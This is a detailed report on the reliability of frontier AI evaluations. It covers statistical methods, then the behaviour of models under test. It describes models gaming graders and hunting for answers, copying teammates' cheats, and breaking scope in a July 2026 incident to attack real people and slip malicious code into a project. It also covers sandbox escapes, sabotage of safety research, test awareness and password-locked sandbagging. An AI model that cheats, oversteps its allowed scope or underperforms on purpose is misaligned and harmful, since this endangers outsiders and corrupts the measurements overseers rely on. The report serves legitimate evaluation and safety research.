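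Their measure of consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Consistency was low across all the models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Even a task that the agent passes at random half the time scores 0.2 on average over five runs, so the measure somewhat overstates the agents' consistency.

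The team also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Some models lost much more accuracy than others on the reworded tasks, and the newest models were generally a little less sensitive to wording. Most models coped well with simulated tool failures and changes in data formats. The measure of sensitivity to wording includes only losses, since any model that did better on the reworded tasks received the maximum score. In tests for a dangerous capability, gains matter more than losses because an attacker will keep whichever wording works.

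Results also vary with the choice of scaffold, and adding tasks does not remove this variation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks and rated the reliability of rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking reflects only lasting differences. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems (a model with a particular scaffold), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

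For the models, their formula is

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_R/(ts))

Here V_M is the variance between models, V_MT and V_MS measure how far particular tasks and scaffolds favour particular models, V_R is the remaining variation, and t and s are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. In an invented example, V_M, V_MT and V_MS are each 1 and V_R is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is 0.64. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67, but six scaffolds with 50 tasks would raise it to 0.83. In the real data, unlimited tasks would have added at most about 0.10.

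METR's finding that two commercial scaffolds gave no significant advantage may therefore not hold for other models and tasks. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should try several scaffolds before trusting a low score.

### Hierarchical models, stopping rules and preregistration

Hardy and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates several sources of variation together and lets results on some tasks inform estimates for others. NIST recommends considering a similar method. Using data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST found that hierarchical models often gave narrower confidence intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. Hierarchical models can also reveal differences that an average hides. For example, a set of models scored about 83 per cent on each of two groups of reasoning questions, but answered each question much more consistently in one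 group than in the other.

Such models are especially useful when evaluators can run each task only a few times. If a model fails a task five times out of five, the obvious estimate of its success rate is zero, which implies that it would also fail a thousand times out of a thousand. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) instead estimates how success rates are distributed across all the tasks, then calculates the expected results over many attempts. It used five runs per task to predict results over 60 attempts and compared the predictions with reference values from 80 runs. On one set of 30 mathematics tasks, the average error fell from 12.9 points with the obvious method to 4.8. On 3,600 science questions, it fell from 13.7 to 1.4.

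The method cannot make up for a shortage of tasks. On a 30-task benchmark with five runs each, the 95 per cent intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide. Tironi and colleagues recommend direct calculation once evaluators have as many runs as attempts they want to predict. They tested only reasoning questions and assumed that attempts are independent, so the method needs checking on long agent tasks before anyone relies on it for a safety decision.

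Adaptive stopping would also save money. Evaluators would check results as they arrive and stop when the estimate is precise enough. But repeated checks can create false findings. If evaluators test five times whether a model differs from a pass mark, using the usual 5 per cent threshold each time, they will report a difference that doesn't exist about 14 per cent of the time. Stopping at the first dangerous event is worse, because it inflates the estimated rate. If the true rate is 1 per cent and evaluators report one divided by the number of runs, their estimates will average about 4.7 per cent. Statisticians can correct for both problems if evaluators fix the stopping rule in advance.

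There is little evidence yet on how well adaptive methods work for dangerous capabilities. Tironi and colleagues cite one 2026 method that selects questions as it goes and can decide how many to use. They also cite research finding that testing only selected questions rarely beats a random sample when the new model is stronger than the earlier ones. Frontier evaluators are nearly always testing such a model, so a random sample of fixed size remains the safer default.

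Preregistration means fixing the research plan before collecting data. The Network calls it best practice and describes a demanding version, in which evaluators write, review and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model. This stops them from choosing whichever measure or subset of tasks gives the result they want. If evaluators make 20 separate comparisons at the 5 per cent significance level and there are no real differences, they have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

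*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrected its main tests for the number of comparisons and labelled the rest exploratory. Its statistical models also allowed for repeated answers to the same prompt.

Evaluators discover broken tasks and refusals only when they analyze transcripts after the runs, which makes it hard to follow a fixed plan. If they may drop any task that looks faulty, they can push the score in either direction, but if they must keep every task, they have to publish a number they know is wrong. As a workable compromise, they can write down in advance what counts as a fault, have someone apply that rule without seeing which model produced the transcript, and publish the score with and without the excluded tasks.

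## Models that cheat or act outside the test

An agent that can run code and search the web can often reach a task's goal more easily without using the skill the task is meant to test. Evaluators call it cheating when a model uses a method that the task forbids or was not meant to allow, with or without intent to deceive.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe two kinds of cheating they found when they searched CAISI's old test logs in late 2025. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended. Successful cheats made up about 0.3 per cent of logs on two well-known benchmarks, but 4.8 per cent on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where some models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the flaw they had been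 given. These figures are lower bounds.

### Why cheating can push a score up or down

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50 without cheating, fails 30 and passes the other 20 by cheating. If evaluators count the cheats as successes, it scores 70 per cent. If they count them as failures, it scores 50 per cent. If they drop those tasks, it scores 50 out of 80, or 62.5 per cent.

The correct score depends on how many of the 20 tasks the model could have solved without cheating. If it could have solved ten, its true score is 60 per cent and all three methods are wrong. The transcript rarely shows how many it could have solved, because a model that has found a shortcut usually doesn't attempt a full solution. Models may cheat mostly when they are stuck, in which case dropping the tasks removes the hardest ones and makes the remaining score too high.

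The rules of a test can also lower a score. CAISI used to tell models on CVE-Bench not to look up "any additional information" about a flaw, although a human researcher would normally download and study the program's source code. Models that obeyed were at a disadvantage to those that didn't, so the score partly measured whether a model followed the instruction. CAISI now allows the source code but not published exploits or detailed analyses of the flaw. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce and no others.

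Cheating also complicates tests of dangerous capabilities, because a real attacker isn't bound by the test's rules. A model that breaks into the marking system instead of its assigned target has failed the task but shown that it can break into a computer system. Evaluators can reasonably count this run as a failure when comparing models on the assigned skill. When estimating the worst a model could do, they should report the cheat separately as evidence of capability.

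### How often models try

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined five models on capture-the-flag challenges, which require hacking within a defined scope and set of rules. All five tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of attempted cheating over 475 runs per model: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview.

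If the runs were independent, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large to be chance, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could be. AISI saw no clear link between cheating and capability, and concluded that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal. Five models from two companies are too few to rule out a trend, but they are evidence against the simple idea that cheating rises with ability. A more capable model that cheats at the same rate could still do more damage and be harder to catch.

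AISI found the cheating with a monitor, another language model that read each run's reasoning and actions and labelled both whole runs and individual actions. The team revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cheats it missed by checking it against cheats that people had identified by hand.

AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cheats. The hand-identified examples are cheats that people had already noticed, so the monitor may miss a larger share of subtle cheats. However, the rates are lower bounds only if the remaining false alarms are fewer than the misses. The rates also include failed attempts, so they cannot be compared with CAISI's figures for successful cheats.

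CAISI built a similar tool and found that it helped to have reviewer models flag too much at first, such as every internet search, and then filter out the false alarms. It ran several reviewer models on each transcript and used their disagreements to find unclear rules. The reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution, because a challenge can hide the target text in so many ways that a legitimate answer may look odd.

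Asking the model whether it cheated takes less effort but is unreliable. The models in AISI's study did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but called it permitted. AISI says some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding, which is another reason to write clear rules.

Reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, was not enough to detect this behaviour either. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes, and The Decoder reports that it wrote none for 87 per cent of its cheating actions. In 40 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action. Some models wrote about whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

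AISI also manually reviews transcripts for the capability results it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated these results. That assurance covers only the kinds of cheating its reviewers can recognise.

### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can ruin a measurement even when evaluators catch it. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same simple scaffold. In some runs the model extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50 per cent time horizon in three ways.

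| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can reliably measure |

The estimates differ so much because a strong model's horizon depends on a few long tasks. When METR dropped the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the most informative tasks. The fitted curve could then fall to 50 per cent at almost any task length, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. When METR counted the cheating runs as successes, the model had too few failures on long tasks for the curve to fall to 50 per cent within the range of task lengths tested.

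METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest counts as successes some tasks that the model did not solve as intended. The middle one rests on too little data. The lowest assumes that the model would have failed every task on which it cheated, so it is an underestimate if the model could have solved some of them legitimately. However, any cheating that METR missed on a long task would count as a real success and raise this estimate. METR adds that the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have found a different rate.

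METR instead had to judge GPT-5.6 Sol's ability from benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend. It believed that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research, and would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgement is sensible, but much weaker than a measurement. The scores came from the developer, and an argument from the trend would miss a sudden jump in ability, which is one of the main things an independent test should detect.

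METR also found some reassurance in the misbehaviour. OpenAI had detected its model cheating and concealing things, and had shared the incidents, which suggested to METR that the company would also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The first half of this argument is weaker, because a company that catches overt misbehaviour may still miss a model that is trying to hide.

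### Cheating that spreads between agents

AISI and METR measured how agents behave when each works on its own task, but companies increasingly have agents work in teams and build on each other's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when one agent in a team cheats. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

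Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. So an agent could pass only by breaking a rule, which made cheating easy to identify.

Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. When agents could open a shared record containing a teammate's cheat, marked as accepted, 94 per cent of those who saw the cheat also cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4 per cent cheated.

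Rejecting the cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected code still contained a method that worked on the faulty test. Approval also affected copying, which fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

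An honest teammate's warning in the team chat worked much better if it came early. After the warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the record had marked it as accepted.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on new work in the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent, so most of the effect depended on the agent still being able to see the earlier conversation.

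Vaid concludes that tests of single agents miss this kind of misconduct, and that evaluators should let agents see the graded work of others. The case for this is strong because the weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both settings. A low cheating rate for an agent tested alone therefore doesn't establish that it will rarely cheat when it can see others' graded work.

But agents also cheated when working alone. When given one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Evaluators should therefore vary what they tell agents about grading, as well as whether agents can see each other's work.

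It is uncertain whether the results extend to other settings, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Cheating also varied greatly between problems. In networks of 256 agents, it rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds on one problem, while none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second. Models differed too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may not hold in other settings.

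Agents can influence each other even when evaluators intend to test them separately. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. The usual error calculations require runs to be independent, and these no longer were. The agents also took more serious actions on the public internet.

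### The July 2026 incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both were common practice in tests of a model's full ability.

AISI found that agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 actions outside the test that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35. Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by a single agent. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases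 harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The team had relied on general security monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions during the evaluation.

AISI explains that the agents were trying to complete the task. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the intended scope. The prompt was only part of the cause, because some agents that had everything they needed also went outside the test. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier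 models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

AISI's cheating study describes an earlier case in which a misconfigured cyber test was impossible to complete. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it attempted to reach AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service and set off a security alert. Faulty tasks can therefore create safety problems as well as wrong scores.

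### The October follow-up

In the most serious run, the agent had called the people it targeted personas, as though they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this belief mattered. The researchers replayed the run in a simulation with no internet connection, starting just before the agent submitted its code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

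After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. When allowed to continue, it still attacked in every run the team observed, even after 16 edits. With an added section instructing it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question, and was clear in three models when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real.

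A model's answers to questions about right and wrong are a poor predictor of what it will do halfway through a long, difficult task. To learn a model's propensities, evaluators need to observe its behavior during such tasks.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers who use these assistants also have such files. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found, in any model, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, probably driven by the aim of finishing the task, but say that their evidence for the cause is indirect. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept the excuse, and they note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar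 incident at the company for this reason.

To test whether the behaviour was specific to one run, the team built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given when it did not attempt one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
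| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros need different interpretations. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it predicted that the attack would fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model often ran out of context. Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also identified the tests as tests more often, and the team could not tell whether this or a real improvement in behaviour explained the better results.

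Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat attacks on simulated people as important evidence, even when the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. The July incident supports this advice over the objection that such attacks are harmless and these rates therefore overstate the danger. In that incident, an agent had reasoned the same way about real people.

### Realism against containment

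In several other tests, models have reached systems outside the test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases because the search left out the set that contained it. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or greater severity. OpenAI has reported an incident in which its models, running with reduced safeguards, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered third-party systems.

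AISI opened the internet connection deliberately, Anthropic's partner left it open by mistake, and OpenAI's models found their own way onto the internet. A ban on internet access would have prevented only the first case, so evaluators also need to check that the ban works. In March 2026, AISI released a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the isolated environment in which evaluators run them.

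After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports on 1 October that it could resume most testing after making three changes:

- It tightened its controls on internet access, which staff must now justify for each test instead of granting by default.
- It introduced live monitoring, designed to flag or block actions outside the scope of a test as they happen.
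- It reassessed the design of its tests and their environments, having promised extra checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route.

Campbell (2026) reports that OpenAI also cut off internet access for frontier model training in October, after a series of incidents. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends limited permissions, credentials that expire quickly and rehearsed emergency shutdowns. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. A direct instruction was ignored in 3 of the 25 runs, which is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

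Containment makes tests less realistic, because real attackers have the internet, but for many tests the effect is probably small. CAISI found that agents used the internet mostly to install software packages. It now runs coding tests entirely offline, and in cyber tests it allows package installation and a list of approved sites. This keeps most of the legitimate uses while making it harder to look up answers, so the same restriction helps with both security and valid scores. For tasks that need the open internet, evaluators have to accept a lower score or build a convincing imitation of it.

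A simulated test works less well for measuring how a model behaves, because the model may detect the simulation. In 89 per cent of the 100-scenario runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated, which makes its 32 per cent result hard to interpret. A realistic test avoids this problem but exposes people who never agreed to take part.

In the July incident, AISI saw autonomy and deception more clearly than it ever had in the real world, and one could argue that this justified the risk. AISI later reproduced the behaviour in simulation, with nobody at risk, which suggests that evaluators should look there first. It also suggests that AISI (2026) is right that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. But AISI knew what to simulate only because of the incident, so the reproduction does not prove that simulations alone would have revealed the problem.

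Live monitoring is a partial solution, because evaluators can leave agents with more access if they can stop them in time. Monitoring depends on being able to tell what the agent is doing, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Monitoring also brings back METR's scoring problem, because when a run is stopped, nobody knows whether the agent would have solved the task legitimately. Evaluators should decide beforehand how to score stopped runs, and publish how many there were.

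## Models that recognise a test or hold back, and what their internals show

Anthropic's newer models may have done better in the simulated hacking challenges partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. This awareness is a problem when the model then behaves differently than it would in real use.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, can make capability tests misleading because a low score may hide a dangerous skill. Test awareness mainly affects tests of propensity, since a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. The two can occur separately, because a model can recognise a test and still do its best, and a developer can train a model to fail biology questions without the model having any notion of tests. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*,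 add that developers could cause sandbagging by accident. Training meant to delete dangerous knowledge may only suppress it, and training a model not to refuse may teach it to give poor answers instead.

A transcript may not reveal whether a model recognised a test or held back. A model that declines to sabotage a project because sabotage is wrong can produce the same text as one that declines because it suspects a test. A model that doesn't know an answer and one that withholds it both get the question wrong. Repeating the same test doesn't help, so evaluators have to change something and watch the effect, or examine the model's internals.

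### Three ways to measure awareness

Evaluators can count how often a model mentions, without prompting, that it may be in a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a case from 2024, before anyone measured this, in which Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned that it was being tested during an information-retrieval task. Evaluators can also ask the model directly, during or after a task, whether it thinks the task is a test. A third method is to show the model transcripts from tests and from real use and see whether it can tell them apart. The first two measures mean little without the third, because a model that calls everything a test would seem perfectly aware if it saw only tests.

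Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) used this comparison in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models to estimate how likely each was to come from a test. They scored the estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline.

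Larger models seem to be better at detecting tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability increased with model size in several open-weight families, following a power law.

By April 2026, the leading models no longer had difficulty making the distinction, at least in one demanding test. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues had four Claude models act as research agents inside an AI company, with opportunities to undermine the safety research they were doing. The 297 scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatened the model's continued operation. None of the models sabotaged anything unprompted.

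The team then gave the models transcripts in which an agent had already begun to sabotage the work, and let them carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7 in none.

Opus 4.7 has the best record on this test. But according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026), it also mentioned being tested in 21.7 per cent of the runs without planted sabotage, the highest rate UK AISI had recorded. When the team asked afterwards, all four models classified every transcript with planted sabotage as a test. UK AISI reports that they could also reliably tell its scenarios from real use, so they were not calling everything a test.

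The 21.7 per cent rate counts only unprompted mentions, so it misses every case where the model recognises the test but doesn't write it down. The 100 per cent rate comes from asking the model directly, which may overcount because the question suggests the idea to a model that might not have considered it while working. The rate of suspicion during the task, when it could have affected behaviour, is probably somewhere in between, but neither method can determine the exact rate.

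Setting aside the runs in which Opus 4.7 mentioned a test may not leave only runs in which it was unaware of one, because the model could have recognised a test without saying so. The scenarios that prompted a mention may also have been the least believable, in which case the runs with and without a mention would differ in more than awareness.

In the continuation test, the model may also detect that it did not write the earlier part of the transcript, which Kirk and colleagues call prefill awareness. This is another confound, because a model may be less likely to continue sabotage that it recognises as someone else's. Prefill awareness was low in all four models, so it probably doesn't explain much of the difference between them.

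Results on evaluation awareness in system cards, the reports developers publish about new models, are hard to compare. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) points out that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all observed such awareness in their models but measure it differently, with some metrics capturing what a model represents internally and others what it says or does. A lower figure from one company is therefore not evidence that its models are less aware. A shared benchmark would help, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is one attempt to provide one.

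### Does awareness change behaviour?

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers raise or lower the model's suspicion that it is being tested and measure any change in how it acts.

Making models more aware that they are being evaluated can lower their scores. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompt text designed to raise this awareness, and the models underperformed more, except on programming tasks. On those, models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to sandbag but still produced correct code. The paper suggests that code is harder to sabotage because it must be valid and run, and that evaluations with this kind of structured output may be more reliable than multiple-choice or free-form ones. That would help cybersecurity tests, but the result is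 weak evidence for trusting them, because the models may only have been bad at writing plausible failures and could get better at it.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make a safety technique look more effective than it is. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained reasoning models to consult written rules against covert action before acting. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* (2025), covert actions fell sharply, but part of the improvement reflected the models' awareness of being evaluated rather than better values.

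The October investigation of Mythos 5 instead added evidence that the target of the attack was a real person. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 attacked even when they said the person was real, so a belief that they were in a simulation cannot fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis because it so often suspected that it was in a simulation.

These results make test awareness difficult to correct for. A model that suspects a test may behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, so evaluators can't assume that the true rate of bad behaviour is higher than the measured rate.

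### Building tests from real use

If models recognise tests because the tests look artificial, building tests from real material should help. Kirk and colleagues ran their agents inside Claude Code, the coding product Anthropic's customers use, and based the tasks on eight real research codebases, rewritten to look like internal Anthropic projects. Another model simulated the agents' tool responses.

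An earlier case study compared transcripts from this set-up with records of UK AISI staff using Claude Code in their own work. According to the April 2026 highlights, models did little better than chance at telling the two apart. The set-up's transcripts also looked less like a test than those from Petri, the open-source auditing tool the team built on, in 74 per cent of paired comparisons.

The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios even though the software environment no longer revealed that they were tests. The remaining clue was the task itself, which was suspicious because it left an agent unsupervised on research that would limit its own autonomy, with a convenient chance to spoil the results. A more believable task would make sabotage less tempting, so evaluators would need many more runs to observe any.

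Real requests avoid the problem of invented ones. For Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, researchers took 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from free-tier users of AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, and used automated raters to look for problem behaviours in the model's reasoning and answers. They warned that many of the raters' positives were probably false. Few ordinary requests give a model any opportunity to misbehave, and when real cases are that rare, even an accurate rater's positives will be mostly false. Real prompts are good evidence about everyday behaviour but not about rare situations with high stakes.

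Even when a task is believable, small details of the test system can reveal that it is a test. UK AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox after taking steps to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

UK AISI acknowledges in the case study that even a perfectly realistic test could miss a sophisticated model that sabotages work only when it is confident of success. Such a model would behave well if it thought it might get caught, even if it believed the situation was real.

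### What a suspiciously low score can show

A model's score can sometimes reveal sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows an idea from clinical psychology for detecting patients who exaggerate memory problems. Someone who knows nothing will score at about chance on a forced-choice test, so someone who scores well below chance must know the answers and be avoiding them.

For example, on 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. A score of 10 is about 3.5 standard deviations below that average, and a model that simply didn't know the answers would almost never score that low.

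The small models in these experiments didn't sandbag that way. When researchers told them to underperform, they favoured certain positions in the list of options. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B chose option E 31.8 per cent of the time and option F 26.1 per cent. If the correct answers are spread evenly across positions, a model that always picks E still scores at chance, so the below-chance test doesn't catch it. The lopsided answers are a clue, but a more capable model could imitate a normal pattern of answers as well as a normal score.

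The below-chance test is also no use for most dangerous capabilities. An agent that has to break into a server has almost no chance of succeeding by luck, so even a score of zero would not be suspiciously far below chance.

### Ten detection methods in an auditing game

The most thorough comparison of ways to detect sandbagging is the game that Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran in 2025. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained the models.

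Two of the five were sandbaggers. The red team trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to imitate a much weaker 8-billion-parameter model unless the input contained a hidden password. The score rose when the red team supplied the password, so everyone could later verify that the ability was still there. Cedar underperformed on nearly everything, while Oak did so only on hacking challenges. Oak's password was a two-space indent in the description of its tools, and it performed badly with the usual four.

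The other three models were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to mislead the blue team. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched between languages while reasoning. The third, Yew, was a copy of the weak 8-billion-parameter model with extra layers that only made it look bigger.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours, could not train the models, and classified one of the five correctly. Calling every model honest would have given three correct answers. The team was at least 90 per cent confident that each of the honest models was sandbagging, and wrote that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. It had the same weak model as Yew available as a trusted reference, but it expected a larger model to do better and mistook Yew's ordinary incompetence for deceit.

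In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could train the models. It now caught Cedar and cleared Maple but changed its mind about Oak, so it got two of the five models right. After the game, once the answers were known, the researchers tried more methods.

| Method | What evaluators do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Look for implausible mistakes, by hand and with AI tools | Missed Cedar and raised false alarms about honest models |
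| Prompting | Try many prompts and look for a jump in the score | No clear gap between sandbaggers and honest models |
| User persona attacks | Have the model generate the prompts it expects, in case it gives itself away | Sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more than honest models |
| Deception probes | Train a simple classifier on internal activity during honest and dishonest statements | Pointed to Cedar, failed on Oak, and reacted to double negatives |
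| Sandbagging probes (after the game) | Train the classifier on examples of sandbagging instead | About as useful as deception probes |
| Fuzzing (after the game) | Add random noise to the weights, which may disrupt the sandbagging | Small, inconsistent gains, also seen without sandbagging |
| Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Break internal activity into features that people can label | Some suspicious features, but a risk of false alarms |
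| Training on the same task | Fine-tune on one correct example from the test | Restored both sandbaggers, but also raised some honest models' scores |
| Training on other tasks | Fine-tune on a different test and look for a wider improvement | Worked on Cedar, not on Oak |
| Anti-refusal training | Train the model to comply with harmful requests | No gain, and worse scores on most tasks |

Methods that rely on reading transcripts failed mainly because Cedar's mistakes were real mistakes made by a weaker model. In a practice round, the red team built one sandbagger using examples from a model told to underperform. This sandbagger's errors were sometimes obviously intentional, and the blue team caught it by reading its transcripts.

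Training on a single correct example clearly worked best, though it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. In post-game tests, one example raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13, so much of the gain did not come from hidden ability. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, also gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test, which would tend to inflate small improvements in models that were not sandbagging.

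For many safety decisions, it doesn't matter why a model scores higher after training. An evaluator who wants to know the worst a model could do can train it on the task and use the higher score, as Taylor and colleagues recommend developers do for now. The reason does matter if the evaluator wants to know whether the model was deceiving anyone, since deception would cast doubt on all its other results too.

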